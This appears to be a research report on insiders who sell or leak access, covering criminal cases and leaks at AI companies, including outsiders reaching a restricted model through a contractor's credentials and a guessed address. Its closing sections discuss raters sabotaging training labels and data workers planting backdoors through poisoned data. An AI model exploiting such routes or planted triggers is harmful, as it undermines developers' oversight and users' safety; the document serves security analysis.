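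Continuous vetting would have had a good chance of flagging Alexis, whom police arrested in 2008 and again in 2010 after he fired a gun in his flat. It would probably have missed Thompson's video calls with a man linked to Hezbollah and Bishop's relationship with a Chinese student, whom he disguised as a man on his forms, because neither relationship left a court or credit record. Monitoring work computers can catch some of what vetting misses, as it did in Thompson's case.

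### What vetting may prevent

Defenders of vetting reply that most of its value comes from deterring people and removing some before they do harm, rather than from catching spies. The National Research Council partly agreed. It thought polygraph tests were poor at detecting spies but probably deterred some violations, discouraged some unsuitable applicants and prompted some confessions. In the economic model, a person who overestimates the chance of being caught will demand a higher price to betray the client.

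Removal could also be worthwhile despite many mistakes. Suppose adjudicators refuse 200 of 10,000 people, and those 200 would have betrayed the client at a rate of five in 1,000, five times the base rate in the earlier example. Refusing them prevents one betrayal and turns away 199 people who would have been loyal. That would be absurd for a payroll office but might be justified for a unit that holds the names of informants, though the 199 would bear much of the harm.

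The case for removal depends on that fivefold difference, which nobody has measured. Herbig and Wiskoff found that very few spies seek access intending to betray it, which suggests that checks before hiring have few committed traitors to find. These checks may still exclude people who would have turned later under pressure, but continuous vetting is better able to detect that pressure when it arises.

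Deterrence is just as hard to measure, because a person who decides not to sell a secret leaves no record. Deterrence also depends on what people believe about the polygraph, so an agency that relies on it has reason not to publicize the test's error rate. The National Research Council warned that officials who trust the polygraph too much may relax their other precautions.

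## Criminal cases of contractors who sold access

Unlike people deterred by vetting, Peter Williams left a detailed record of his choice. He signed a contract for each of the eight hacking tools he sold to a Russian broker between 2022 and 2025, and FBI agents later obtained copies of the contracts and receipts for the payments. His case allows a closer test of the theory than most because it shows what he earned, what the buyer offered and when he accepted.

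### Peter Williams and the Russian broker

Williams worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before joining one of the firms that became Trenchant, the hacking-tools unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant develops zero-day exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws before the maker can fix them. The tools he stole were meant only for the US government and select allies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Williams betrayed both his employer, which owned the trade secrets, and those governments, to which he was a contractor.

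In April 2022 he set up an email account under the name John Taylor and contacted Operation Zero, a broker known to supply the Russian government. They agreed on $240,000 in cryptocurrency for the first tool, with further payments if it worked and if he kept it up to date. Later contracts had similar terms. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that the contracts were worth more than $4 million in total, of which he collected about $1.3 million. He earned more than $2.25 million from his job over the same period, including more than $775,000 in 2024.

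In September 2023, the broker Operation Zero announced it was raising its prices for some mobile phone exploits to between $200,000 and $20 million. That December, Williams signed a contract to sell one tool for $2 million. That amount was consistent with a price Operation Zero had advertised in September, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*.

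Trenchant made Williams general manager in October 2024. The same month, it learned that a foreign broker had some of its code, and it put Williams in charge of the person investigating the leak. The inquiry found no break-in to the secure network. It found only that a former employee had gone online from a device that was supposed to stay disconnected. In February 2025, Williams told a developer by video call that the company suspected him of working for another firm and was suspending him. The company later fired the developer, who denied taking anything. Prosecutors said Williams stood by while the developer took the blame for Williams's thefts.

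Williams knew the FBI was running its own investigation, but in June 2025 he agreed to sell an eighth tool for $500,000 and sent the code to the broker days before a voluntary interview with agents. In the interview he explained how an insider could have taken the code, and he later admitted that he had used this method. He confessed in August, when agents showed him their evidence.

Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors asked for nine years in prison, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months. CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* notes that neither Trenchant nor L3Harris was accused of wrongdoing in the criminal case. But Trenchant discovered the thefts only because its code turned up abroad, two and a half years after the first sale.

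### Why a well-paid executive sold

Three of the theory's four predictions don't help explain this case. Trenchant never stopped paying Williams, it promoted him when he might have feared dismissal, and neither the company nor the governments it served were collapsing.

The remaining prediction, that higher offers lead to more betrayal, fits this case better. Prosecutors said he chose Operation Zero because it paid the highest rates on the open market. If prosecutors numbered the tools in the order he sold them, he sold one in the 20 months before the $2 million contract and seven in the 18 months that began with it. Higher prices may have led him to sell again, but they can't explain his first sale, and after getting away with one theft he might have tried again at the old price. Prosecutors also never said whether he was selling phone exploits, the kind whose prices had risen.

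A rough calculation suggests that he thought detection unlikely. At his 2024 pay, he would lose about $5.6 million over 87 months, without counting his freedom or reputation. Against that loss alone, the first $240,000 was worth taking only if he put the risk of detection below about 4 percent. He earned less in 2022 and may have expected a shorter sentence, so the limit was probably somewhat higher. He had good reason to feel safe, since his access let him see all activity on the secure network, including its logs.

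Later sales added less risk because he already faced prison if anyone discovered the first one. Suppose that in June 2025 he put the chance of detection at 30 percent if he stopped and 35 percent if he sold another tool. The extra five points would cost him about $280,000 on average, well below the $500,000 he was due to receive. If he had never sold anything before, a 35 percent risk would have cost him almost $2 million. A seller who has already committed a serious crime may therefore need much less money to commit the next one. The economic model's condition for betrayal leaves out this effect because it treats selling as a single decision.

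Williams's defence said he was exhausted and short of money. He told the court that he had suffered from depression and anxiety since early 2020, and his brother wrote that he was under financial pressure as the family's only earner. Prosecutors replied that any money troubles came from his taste for luxury. They said he spent about $1.3 million on indulgences, including more than $718,000 on holidays and $300,000 towards a house in Washington. His lawyer said he was trying to make up for his absences from his family.

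Williams and his relatives wrote the letters about his state of mind to a judge who was about to sentence him, so the letters have the same weakness as the explanations of convicted spies. Williams acknowledged that depression and burnout had not caused the crimes, and exhaustion is a poor explanation for three years of negotiated contracts. The claim about money is harder to dismiss, since people who spend more than they earn can feel poor on almost any salary. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang offered a similar explanation for why Ghana's police took larger bribes after their pay doubled.

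### An IT worker in Brazil

In Brazil, C&M Software connects smaller banks to PIX, the central bank's instant payment system. At the end of June 2025, thieves who had bought access to its systems for about $2,700 sent fraudulent payments from the accounts of several financial institutions.

Police in São Paulo arrested João Nazareno Roque, a 48-year-old IT operator, a few days later. Correio Braziliense's *O maior ataque hacker da história do país* (2025) describes him as an outsourced worker at C&M and says he confessed. He allegedly received R$5,000 for his login details and another R$10,000 for helping to build a tool to divert the money, according to Security Affairs' *IT Worker arrested for selling access in $100M PIX cyber heist*. These police claims date from his arrest, before any court had tested them.

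Estimates of the loss vary. One institution, BMP, told police it had lost R$541 million, and two unnamed banks reportedly lost R$104 million and R$49 million, according to LACNIC (2025), the internet address registry for Latin America. CyberInsider puts the total at about R$800 million ($140 million) from six institutions. The Daily Hodl (2025) reports that police said they had blocked about half the stolen money. The fraud came to light within days because the money was missing, and police then traced the break-in to an employee's account.

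CyberInsider reports that Roque had recently moved into a junior development job. It therefore seems unlikely that his employer was about to dismiss him, although published accounts don't give his salary or contract terms. They also differ on whether the hackers first approached him in 2024 or 2025.

### Bribes for Coinbase's outsourced support agents

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, used the outsourcing company TaskUs for customer support. In May 2025, Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to copy customer records. The breach affected 69,461 people, and the stolen data included identity documents, bank account numbers and account balances, according to The Record's *Nearly 70,000 impacted by Coinbase breach involving $20 million ransom demand*. Criminals could use such details to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over money.

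The company expected to spend $180 million to $400 million on repairs and refunds (Fortune, 2025). It refused to pay the $20 million ransom and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest.

Agents at the Indian site typically earned $500 to $700 a month, according to teiss' *Bribery scheme at Indian call center*. A bribe equal to ten years' pay at the higher rate would have been $84,000, less than 0.05 percent of Coinbase's lower estimate of the cost.

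Accounts differ on when Coinbase learned of the breach. Cybersecurity Help's *Coinbase confirms insider breach impacting nearly 70K users amid $20M extortion attempt* says it began on 26 December 2024 and went undetected until the ransom demand of 11 May. Cybersecurity Help's *Coinbase data breach linked to bribed Indian support staff at TaskUs* says TaskUs had caught two employees leaking data for bribes and had told Coinbase four months before the public disclosure. Coinbase may have thought those two were an isolated case. A lawsuit against TaskUs makes further claims about what happened there, but these remained unproven, and by September 2025 TaskUs had asked the court to dismiss the suit (Weiss, 2025).

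Criminals had been approaching outsourced staff in this way for years. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, examined a loose group of young hackers in its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The group openly advertised that it would pay employees and suppliers' staff for access. It also targeted outsourcing companies because one support firm's staff can often reach many clients' systems. But the hackers frequently got in by deceiving workers or stealing their passwords, so a break-in through an outsourcing company doesn't show that anyone there took a bribe.

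### Negotiators who worked for the extortionists

Angelo Martino's job at DigitalMint was to negotiate on behalf of clients after criminals had locked their computers with ransomware and demanded money to release them. From April 2023, he also told the criminals, affiliates of a group called BlackCat, how much his clients were prepared to pay and how much their insurance covered.

Five clients of the ransomware negotiator Martino paid a combined $75.3 million, according to CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months*. In one negotiation, Martino offered $1 million on behalf of a hospitality company and called it a very serious offer, while telling the attackers to keep refusing. The company eventually paid almost $16.5 million. It might have had to pay more than $1 million even with an honest negotiator, so the full ransom overstates the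 harm Martino caused.

Martino received a share of the ransoms, and authorities have seized about $10 million of his assets, including a fishing boat and a food truck. He pleaded guilty in April 2026 and received a 70-month sentence in July, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*.

Martino also attacked other companies with Kevin Martin, who became his colleague at DigitalMint, and Ryan Goldberg, an incident-response manager at another security company, Sygnia. Only one victim paid, a ransom of about $1.2 million. BlackCat's administrators took 20 percent, which left about $320,000 for each of the three men if they split the rest equally. Martin and Goldberg pleaded guilty in December 2025 and received four years each, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple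 U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. Nothing in the official accounts suggests that these victims were clients of the attackers' employers, so Martino's sale of negotiating positions is the clearer case of betrayal.

DigitalMint said it had run background checks and that Martino had hidden his conduct from it. It fired him in April 2025, two years after the scheme began, when the Justice Department told it about the investigation. CyberScoop reports that, according to court records, he was already engaged in crime when DigitalMint hired him in 2022. Even so, he may not have taken the job to infiltrate the company, since the government dates his conspiracy with BlackCat only from 2023.

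### The Akhter brothers and the timing of theft

Background checks could easily have caught the twins Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, who had criminal records for the same kind of offence. According to CyberScoop, they pleaded guilty in 2015 to wire fraud, conspiring to hack into the State Department and other crimes they had committed while working as federal contractors. Muneeb was sentenced to 39 months in prison and Sohaib to 24.

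Both later worked for Opexus, a Washington company that provided software to more than 45 federal agencies. Their past came up again when the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of those agencies, ran a background check on Sohaib, The Washington Times (2025) reports. Opexus fired the brothers in an online meeting on 18 February 2025. Over the next few hours they deleted about 96 databases of government information, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*.

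In May 2026, a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in a password and illegally possessing a firearm. The court scheduled his sentencing for September, when he could receive up to 21 years in prison. The verdict did not cover Muneeb, whom the indictment accused of deleting the databases himself, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

Prosecutors haven't shown that the brothers sold access, and revenge explains the deletions better than money does. The deletions also fit the last-period problem, because the brothers had just lost their future pay, so this case can't be used to tell the two explanations apart. The brothers were already acting dishonestly before they were dismissed. On 1 February, more than two weeks before the meeting, Sohaib looked up the password of someone who had filed a discrimination complaint and gave it to Muneeb. Someone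 then used it to get into that person's email.

Carnegie Mellon's case files suggest that insiders more generally are likelier to steal around the time they leave. In *Insider Threat Control* (2011), Hanley and Montelibano report that many insiders who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. The final month is less than 3 percent of a three-year job, so thefts spread evenly over time would rarely fall within it. Some of the clustering may come from detection, since employers often check what people copied only after they resign. Many of these thieves also wanted the material for a new job or a business of their own, so the timing doesn't show that they would betray an employer for payment.

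Williams, Roque, Martino and the bribed support agents all betrayed their clients while still in their jobs. What they were selling may explain the timing. An engineer can take a copied design to a new employer, but a login is worthless once the company closes the account, and a negotiator has nothing to report after he leaves. Williams could have sold copies of his tools when he left, but his contracts also included payment for updates, which probably required continued access. Like the Indian officials in *Corruption Dynamics*, he had future dishonest income to protect.

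### Price and harm

The table compares what these insiders received with the harm they caused, using two estimates of harm each for Williams and Roque. Williams admitted causing a loss of $35 million, but the court later ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and L3Harris, according to Zero Day.

| Case | Price the insider received | Harm | Harm ÷ price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams, using the compensation order | About $1.3 million | $10 million | 8 |
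| Williams, using the admitted loss | About $1.3 million | $35 million | 27 |
| Roque (alleged), BMP only | R$15,000 | R$541 million | 36,000 |
| Roque (alleged), six institutions | R$15,000 | R$800 million | 53,000 |
| Martino | About $10 million, judging by seized assets | $75.3 million in ransoms | 8 |
| Coinbase support agents | No confirmed total | $180 million to $400 million | Unknown |
| Akhter brothers | None known | No published estimate | Not applicable |

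The ratios are rough because the figures for harm measure different things, such as lost business, stolen cash and ransoms. Williams's figures leave out any damage done with the tools, which the US intelligence community described to the court in a sealed statement. If Brazilian police recovered half the stolen money, Roque's higher ratio would fall from 53,000 to about 27,000. The cases are also unrepresentative, because an employee who sells a password that nobody manages to use is unlikely to make the news.

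Even so, the gap between Roque and the other two is too large for these problems to explain. In the economic model, the lowest price a seller will accept does not depend on the client's loss. The table below shows two hypothetical insiders who could each cause a client to lose $100 million. Both expect a 10 percent chance of detection and have no moral qualms.

| | Support agent | Senior executive |
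|---|---|---|
| Yearly pay above the next-best job | $2,400 | $200,000 |
| Value today of that future premium | $21,600 | $1.8 million |
| Penalty if caught, in money terms | $10,000 | $5 million |
| Lowest acceptable price | $3,160 | $680,000 |

A buyer would approach the support agent. If the client's potential loss rose to $200 million, the agent's minimum price would stay the same unless the larger crime also brought a more thorough investigation or a longer sentence.

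Sellers can get more than the minimum they would accept if they know what their access is worth and few others can supply it. Williams sold scarce tools to a broker that advertised its prices, and Martino took a share of the ransom, so his income rose with his clients' losses. That may be why the ratio was so much lower in their cases. A support agent has much less bargaining power, because a buyer who finds one agent too expensive can approach another.

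The number of people with the same access therefore matters as much as what each earns. If 100 agents can open the same records and each independently has a 2 percent chance of accepting a bribe, a buyer who approaches all of them has an 87 percent chance of finding at least one seller. With ten agents, the chance is 18 percent.

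## Leaks and unauthorised access at AI companies

AI companies let many outsiders use unreleased models and hire thousands more to write and grade training data. A buyer who approached enough of these people might well find a seller. But in the best-known leaks so far, outsiders gave access away or shared it with friends, and there is no sign that anyone paid them.

The leaks exposed different things. A developer can cut off someone who uses its model through systems that it or one of its vendors controls, but not someone who has copied the weights. Training secrets, such as the instructions that graders follow, might help a rival improve its own model but don't give it a working copy of the developer's.

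### LLaMA, Mistral and Sora

In February 2023, Meta announced its LLaMA language models and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download the files. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process but kept sharing the models with researchers. Nobody has publicly established who leaked the weights or why. The leaker is unlikely to have sold them, since, like Snowden, they made the files public.

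Meta didn't pay the approved researchers, so they were not contractors and had no wages to lose by leaking. They risked their future access and their reputations, but only if Meta could tell whose copy had been leaked.

The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model's weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was his company's and blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. He said it was a compressed version of an old model and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a copy. His account suggests the employee was eager to share the model rather than greedy, but Mensch had a reason to play down a leak by a customer. Mistral could not have secured this person's loyalty with higher wages, because it did not employ them.

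In November 2024, a group of artists testing OpenAI's video generator, Sora, opened it to the public. They accused OpenAI of using them as "public relations instruments" to cover up its record of using protected works, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman recibe una citación judicial en vivo* (2025). Their open letter also complained that artists were doing unpaid testing for a very rich company. OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary.

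The artists put up a web page that passed the public's requests to Sora using their own access, and OpenAI ended the leak within hours by suspending that access. Infobae describes this as a leak of the software, but the artists never had Sora's weights. They acted openly and explained themselves at the time, so their stated motive is more credible than one a defendant offers before sentencing. However, they complained about both pay and principle, and nobody can tell whether paying them would have prevented the protest.

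### The Claude Mythos Preview case

The Mythos case is closer to this report's subject because it reportedly involved a contractor's employee. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems first.

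Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. The members belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord where people gathered information about unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). The screenshots and live demonstration they gave Bloomberg are good evidence that they could use the model, but weaker evidence of how they got in.

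A group of users accessed Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos model with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named earlier models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the knowledge behind the guess came from data that hackers had taken from Mercor, a data vendor.

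Anthropic confirmed much less. It told CBS News (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*) that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, meaning the systems an outside firm uses to work with Anthropic's models. The table separates Anthropic's statements from the press accounts, most of which repeat Bloomberg's.

| | Anthropic's statements | Press accounts |
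|---|---|---|
| Whether outsiders used Mythos | It was investigating a report that they had | They had used it regularly since 7 April |
| Route | The report concerned a vendor's environment | A contract worker's credentials and a guessed address |
| Extent | No sign of activity beyond the vendor or of any effect on Anthropic's own systems | Use of Mythos and, according to one source, of other unreleased models |
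| Motive | No explanation | Curiosity |

None of these accounts says that the group took the model's weights or that anyone paid the worker. They differ on who the other users were. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes the worker opening the model to colleagues, while other outlets describe members of an online group. The difference matters because colleagues at the contractor might have had permission to use some Anthropic models, but strangers on Discord would not have.

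The group itself claims that it acted out of curiosity. Its members reportedly avoided using Mythos for cybersecurity work, which fits that claim, but SiliconANGLE reports that they did so to escape detection. Anyone who wanted to use the model for as long as possible would have done the same, whatever they planned to do with it later.

It's also unclear whether the worker betrayed Anthropic. If he knowingly let others use his login, he misused access the client had granted him, even if he earned nothing and meant no harm. New Zealand's security service might call such a person negligent rather than malicious. If the others used his credentials without his consent, he may only have been careless. The Next Web reports only that the worker appears to have been involved, at least in part.

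Anthropic could end the group's access by closing an account, but could not take back anything the model had already produced. Anthropic reported that its engineers, some with no security training, had asked Mythos to find serious flaws overnight and had working exploits by morning. A malicious user might therefore need only a few days' access to do lasting damage. Nobody has reported that this group caused any such damage.

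David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved organisations probably had access. If 3,000 people could use the model and each independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of sharing it, the chance of at least one leak would be 95 percent, which supports his view. But the worker reportedly belonged to a firm that evaluated models for Anthropic, not to one of the organisations that received Mythos for defensive work, so limiting the number of those organisations would not have prevented access through that worker. Lindner also said that if a random online group could reach the model, China must already have breached it, but he inferred this from how easy the break-in looked and offered no evidence.

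Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its inquiry. Accounts of the contractor's role and the worker's motive still rely on Bloomberg's reporting, much of which came from one unnamed person.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, bankers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. In late March 2026 it disclosed that hackers had broken in, and it traced the attack to a flaw linked to LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects software to AI models. Published accounts give no sign that any of its workers helped the hackers.

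*Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, by Kannegieter, reports that a group calling itself Lapsus$ claimed on 30 March to have stolen four terabytes of data, including workers' profiles, video interviews and source code. The US Cyber Safety Review Board had described hackers using the same name as willing to pay suppliers' staff for access, but the shared name does not show that the same people were involved or that they used the same method. Futurism reports that TechCrunch journalists saw a sample that included material about Mercor's internal messages and videos of its AI systems talking to workers. The sample shows that the hackers had some real data, but it doesn't confirm that they had four terabytes.

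The hackers allegedly asked $1 million for a copy of the data. Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so this equals about 16 hours of their pay. The hackers could profit at that price because they hadn't paid for the work and could sell the data more than once. No buyer has come forward or been named publicly.

Kannegieter expects AI companies trying to catch up, especially those in China, to seek out such data. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of training their models on huge numbers of Claude's answers, which suggests demand for American companies' methods. But Kannegieter acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the stolen material was training data or trade secrets rather than personal information about experts. Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated, reportedly because it feared that competitors would learn how it trained its models.

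If Quiroz-Gutierrez's account is right, the Mercor breach also inadvertently helped the Discord group work out where Mythos was. The group needed both the stolen data and a login, which came from a worker at a contractor. A client that assessed each vendor separately could miss this risk, because data from one vendor made another vendor's access more dangerous.

### Data contractors and their grievances

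Mercor's workers had complaints long before the breach. New York Magazine reported, according to Futurism's summary, that contracts often ended without warning, shifts were very long, and Mercor did not tell people whose AI they were training. In November 2025, contractors accused the company of dismissing them and then offering them work on another project at a much lower hourly rate. Three class actions in the seven months before the breach concerned Mercor's use of independent contractors. Contractors filed five more suits afterwards over their personal data.

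Many of these workers therefore had both a job that might end tomorrow and a sense of unfair treatment, each of which should in theory weaken loyalty. In Greenberg's pay-cut study, theft rose most where managers barely explained the cut. A worker who loses a project without warning and then sees similar work advertised for less has had no better explanation than those employees did.

Hundreds of contractors were reading real ChatGPT users' prompts and grading the chatbot's answers for OpenAI when internal documents from the work reached the press in September 2026. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a report for the technology news site 404 Media, described instruction guides, internal chat channels, a rating system and users' prompts. The contractors couldn't see usernames, but a summary of a user's earlier conversations sometimes showed where that person lived. OpenAI uses software to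 remove personal details first and acknowledges that some get through.

The leak exposed training methods and private conversations, but not a model. One person who worked with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their chats. The remark suggests concern about privacy, but it was a reply to a question and may not explain why anyone talked to a reporter. Nothing in the report indicates that anyone was paid for the leak or that the source had lost work or pay.

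A week later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) drew on further documents and on three contractors who were not authorised to speak to the press. According to one document, OpenAI's projects could involve more than 10,000 contractors. Vendors had dismissed several contractors for using AI to do work that was meant to reflect human judgment. Mercor said it immediately removes anyone it finds doing this. One dismissed worker told Cox that they got no joy from the job and that AI had given them "a little boost".

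Using AI in this way breaks the contract and may damage the client's model, but it is closer to shirking than to betrayal, because the worker wanted to save effort, not to hurt OpenAI. The economists' account of shirking fits quite well, since a grader who expects the project to end soon has little future pay to lose. Reviewers also have trouble catching it. Their instructions were not to rely on AI-detection software and not to tell workers what had made them suspicious, since telling them would help people hide their AI use.

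A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, said they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, sometimes to sabotage the training. This is the clearest claim of betrayal by a data worker in these reports, but it comes from the worker alone, and Cox does not report that any company found the bad ratings. The contractor said they had felt guilty about doing this kind of work, which suggests an objection to the work itself more than anger about pay.

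The contractor also doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating prompts. That might be true if several people rate each prompt. Suppose 2 percent of raters always choose the worst answer and everyone else chooses the best one. These saboteurs would spoil one prompt in 50 if one person rated each prompt, but only about one in 845 if three people did and the majority decided. Majority voting stops protecting the ratings if many raters share a grievance and act on it together.

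So far, nobody has shown that bad treatment makes data contractors more likely to leak or sabotage. Lawsuits and complaints show that many are aggrieved, and a few have broken their contracts by leaking, but there is no evidence that these are the same people. Even if every leaker had a complaint, that would be weak evidence of a link if most of the 10,000 contractors had one too.

A vendor that cuts pay on one project but not on another could compare the quality of ratings on both before and after the cut, much as Greenberg compared missing stock at three plants. Hidden questions with known answers would show whether contractors had started giving worse ratings, but not whether someone had sent the instruction guide to a journalist or a rival.

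### The OpenAI employee charged over a recording device

In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with trying to record private conversations at the company's San Francisco offices. He has pleaded not guilty. Alfozan was an employee, not a contractor, but the charge is relevant here because it concerns physical access to meeting rooms, which a cleaner or visiting technician might also have.

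OpenAI found the listening device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The room had no camera when the device was installed, but cameras elsewhere showed Alfozan near it almost a dozen times that month. Investigators also point to an unattended bag in another room, which held his wallet, identification and a similar device. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

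Prosecutors wrote in a court filing that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. According to The Standard's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, they said that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and that he had replied "100", a common way of agreeing, to a message saying the country needed him. He had also bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh. His lawyer answered that the engineer had an interview for US citizenship in November.

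If prosecutors could prove that he was gathering information for a future job, the economic model would partly explain his conduct, because even a high salary restrains someone less when he has an attractive outside offer. But a job offer doesn't prove that he agreed to bring secrets with him, since AI engineers receive many such offers.

Officials' public statements went further than the charge. Attorney General Todd Blanche spoke of an alleged attempt to steal sensitive communications and of a threat to national security. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that prosecutors later said they knew of no evidence that the engineer had spied, taken trade secrets or worked for another country's government. The judge, who had first detained him as a flight risk, then said there was "no spy story" before the court and released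 him on a $1 million bond.

At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. If that description is accurate, the recordings are strong evidence that someone recorded the meetings. The trade-secret material is harder to judge because an engineer's job can require him to hold trade secrets. The court set his trial for 20 January, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

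A better-established case involving an employee is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. A grand jury indicted him over the theft of AI trade secrets while he was secretly working for two Chinese companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Ding took thousands of pages of confidential information, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. The article does not mention model weights among the material he took. As in Alfozan's alleged contacts, the attraction seems to have been a position elsewhere rather than a single payment for a file.

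OpenAI had been warning staff about such approaches before Alfozan's arrest. People familiar with its training sessions told the Journal that the company describes approaches involving offers of money, seduction, or a spy befriending an employee at a playground. It also asks staff to wipe whiteboards after meetings in case kitchen or cleaning workers are compromised. These warnings reflect OpenAI's fears and do not measure how often such approaches happen. One security consultant told the newspaper that catching one person means there are "half a dozen out there", but he gave no basis for the number.

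### Whether a contractor has sold model weights

None of these incidents is known to involve a contractor selling weights, and no such sale elsewhere is widely known. The table leaves out the two employee cases.

| Incident | What outsiders obtained | Who let it out | Payment | Could the client cut off access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Unknown | None known | No |
| Mistral, 2024 | Weights of an older model | A customer's employee, according to Mistral | None known | No |
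| Sora, 2024 | Use of the model | Unpaid testers | None known | Yes |
| Mythos, 2026 | Use of the model | A contractor's employee, reportedly | None known | Yes |
| Mercor, 2026 | A vendor's data, extent unknown | Hackers | $1 million allegedly asked | No |
| Project Lily, 2026 | Instructions and users' prompts | Unnamed sources | None known | No |

Model weights leaked only where the developer had already sent the files to outsiders. The Sora testers and the Mythos group could use a model but, as far as anyone has reported, could not copy it. The lack of known sales may therefore be weak evidence of contractors' loyalty, since most of them had no weights to sell.

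Public leaks are also much easier to discover than private sales. Meta and Mistral learned of theirs because the files appeared on public websites, and the Mythos group demonstrated its access to a reporter. A buyer who paid for weights would want to keep them secret. Peter Williams had been selling Trenchant's tools for two and a half years before the company learned that some of the code had turned up abroad, and even then it did not identify him as the seller. A company that bought a rival's weights and ran them on its own machines might never let them out.

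## Who can reach AI models and their weights, and how that access is limited

The damage a disloyal contractor could do depends heavily on what kind of access they have. A developer can close a tester's account in minutes, but once someone has copied a model's weights, the developer can't recall the copy, monitor its use, or stop whoever has it from training away the model's safeguards. The table lists six kinds of access, roughly from least to most.

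| Access | Who typically has it | What a betrayer could sell or change | Whether the developer can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying a model | Customers, and testers before release | A login, the model's answers or news of an unreleased model | Yes, but not answers already given |
| Querying it with safeguards off | Some red-teamers and evaluators | Dangerous answers, or use of the unrestricted model | Yes, but not answers already given |
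| Fine-tuning through an interface (training the model further without seeing its weights) | Business customers and some evaluators | Use of a version that no longer refuses harmful requests | Yes, because the altered version stays on the developer's machines |
| Supplying training data | Data vendors and their workers | Instructions and prompts, or the model's later behaviour | The developer can stop buying data, but may have to retrain the model |
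| Running weights on a partner's machines | Cloud hosts, and customers who run a model on their own premises | A copy of the weights | Only if nobody has made another copy |
| Administering the servers that hold the weights | Staff of the developer or its cloud host, sometimes contractors | The weights, the keys that decrypt them or the logs that would expose a theft | The login, yes; copied weights, no |

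Most red-teamers and data vendors never receive a copy of a model's weights. A red-teamer sends requests to a model running on the developer's servers and gets back only its answers. A data worker may see even less, such as two answers to compare. But people with little access to a model can still influence it. A doctor who writes training examples can change how a model behaves even if she has never used it, while a tester who only asks questions cannot.

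Weights are valuable because anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less for about 750 words. The hypothetical contractor who would betray a client for $192,000 could therefore be selling weights that, in GPT-4's case, cost about 400 times as much to produce.

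Encryption only partly protects weights from the people who run the servers. A developer can encrypt the stored files, but a machine normally has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an administrator with enough control over that machine may then be able to read them.

### What data workers could plant in a model

The contractor who told 404 Media about deliberately choosing bad answers doubted that this did much harm, because hundreds of other people were also rating prompts. Other workers' honest ratings may offer less protection against someone who plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular word or phrase. Researchers call training data that has been altered to create a backdoor "poisoned".

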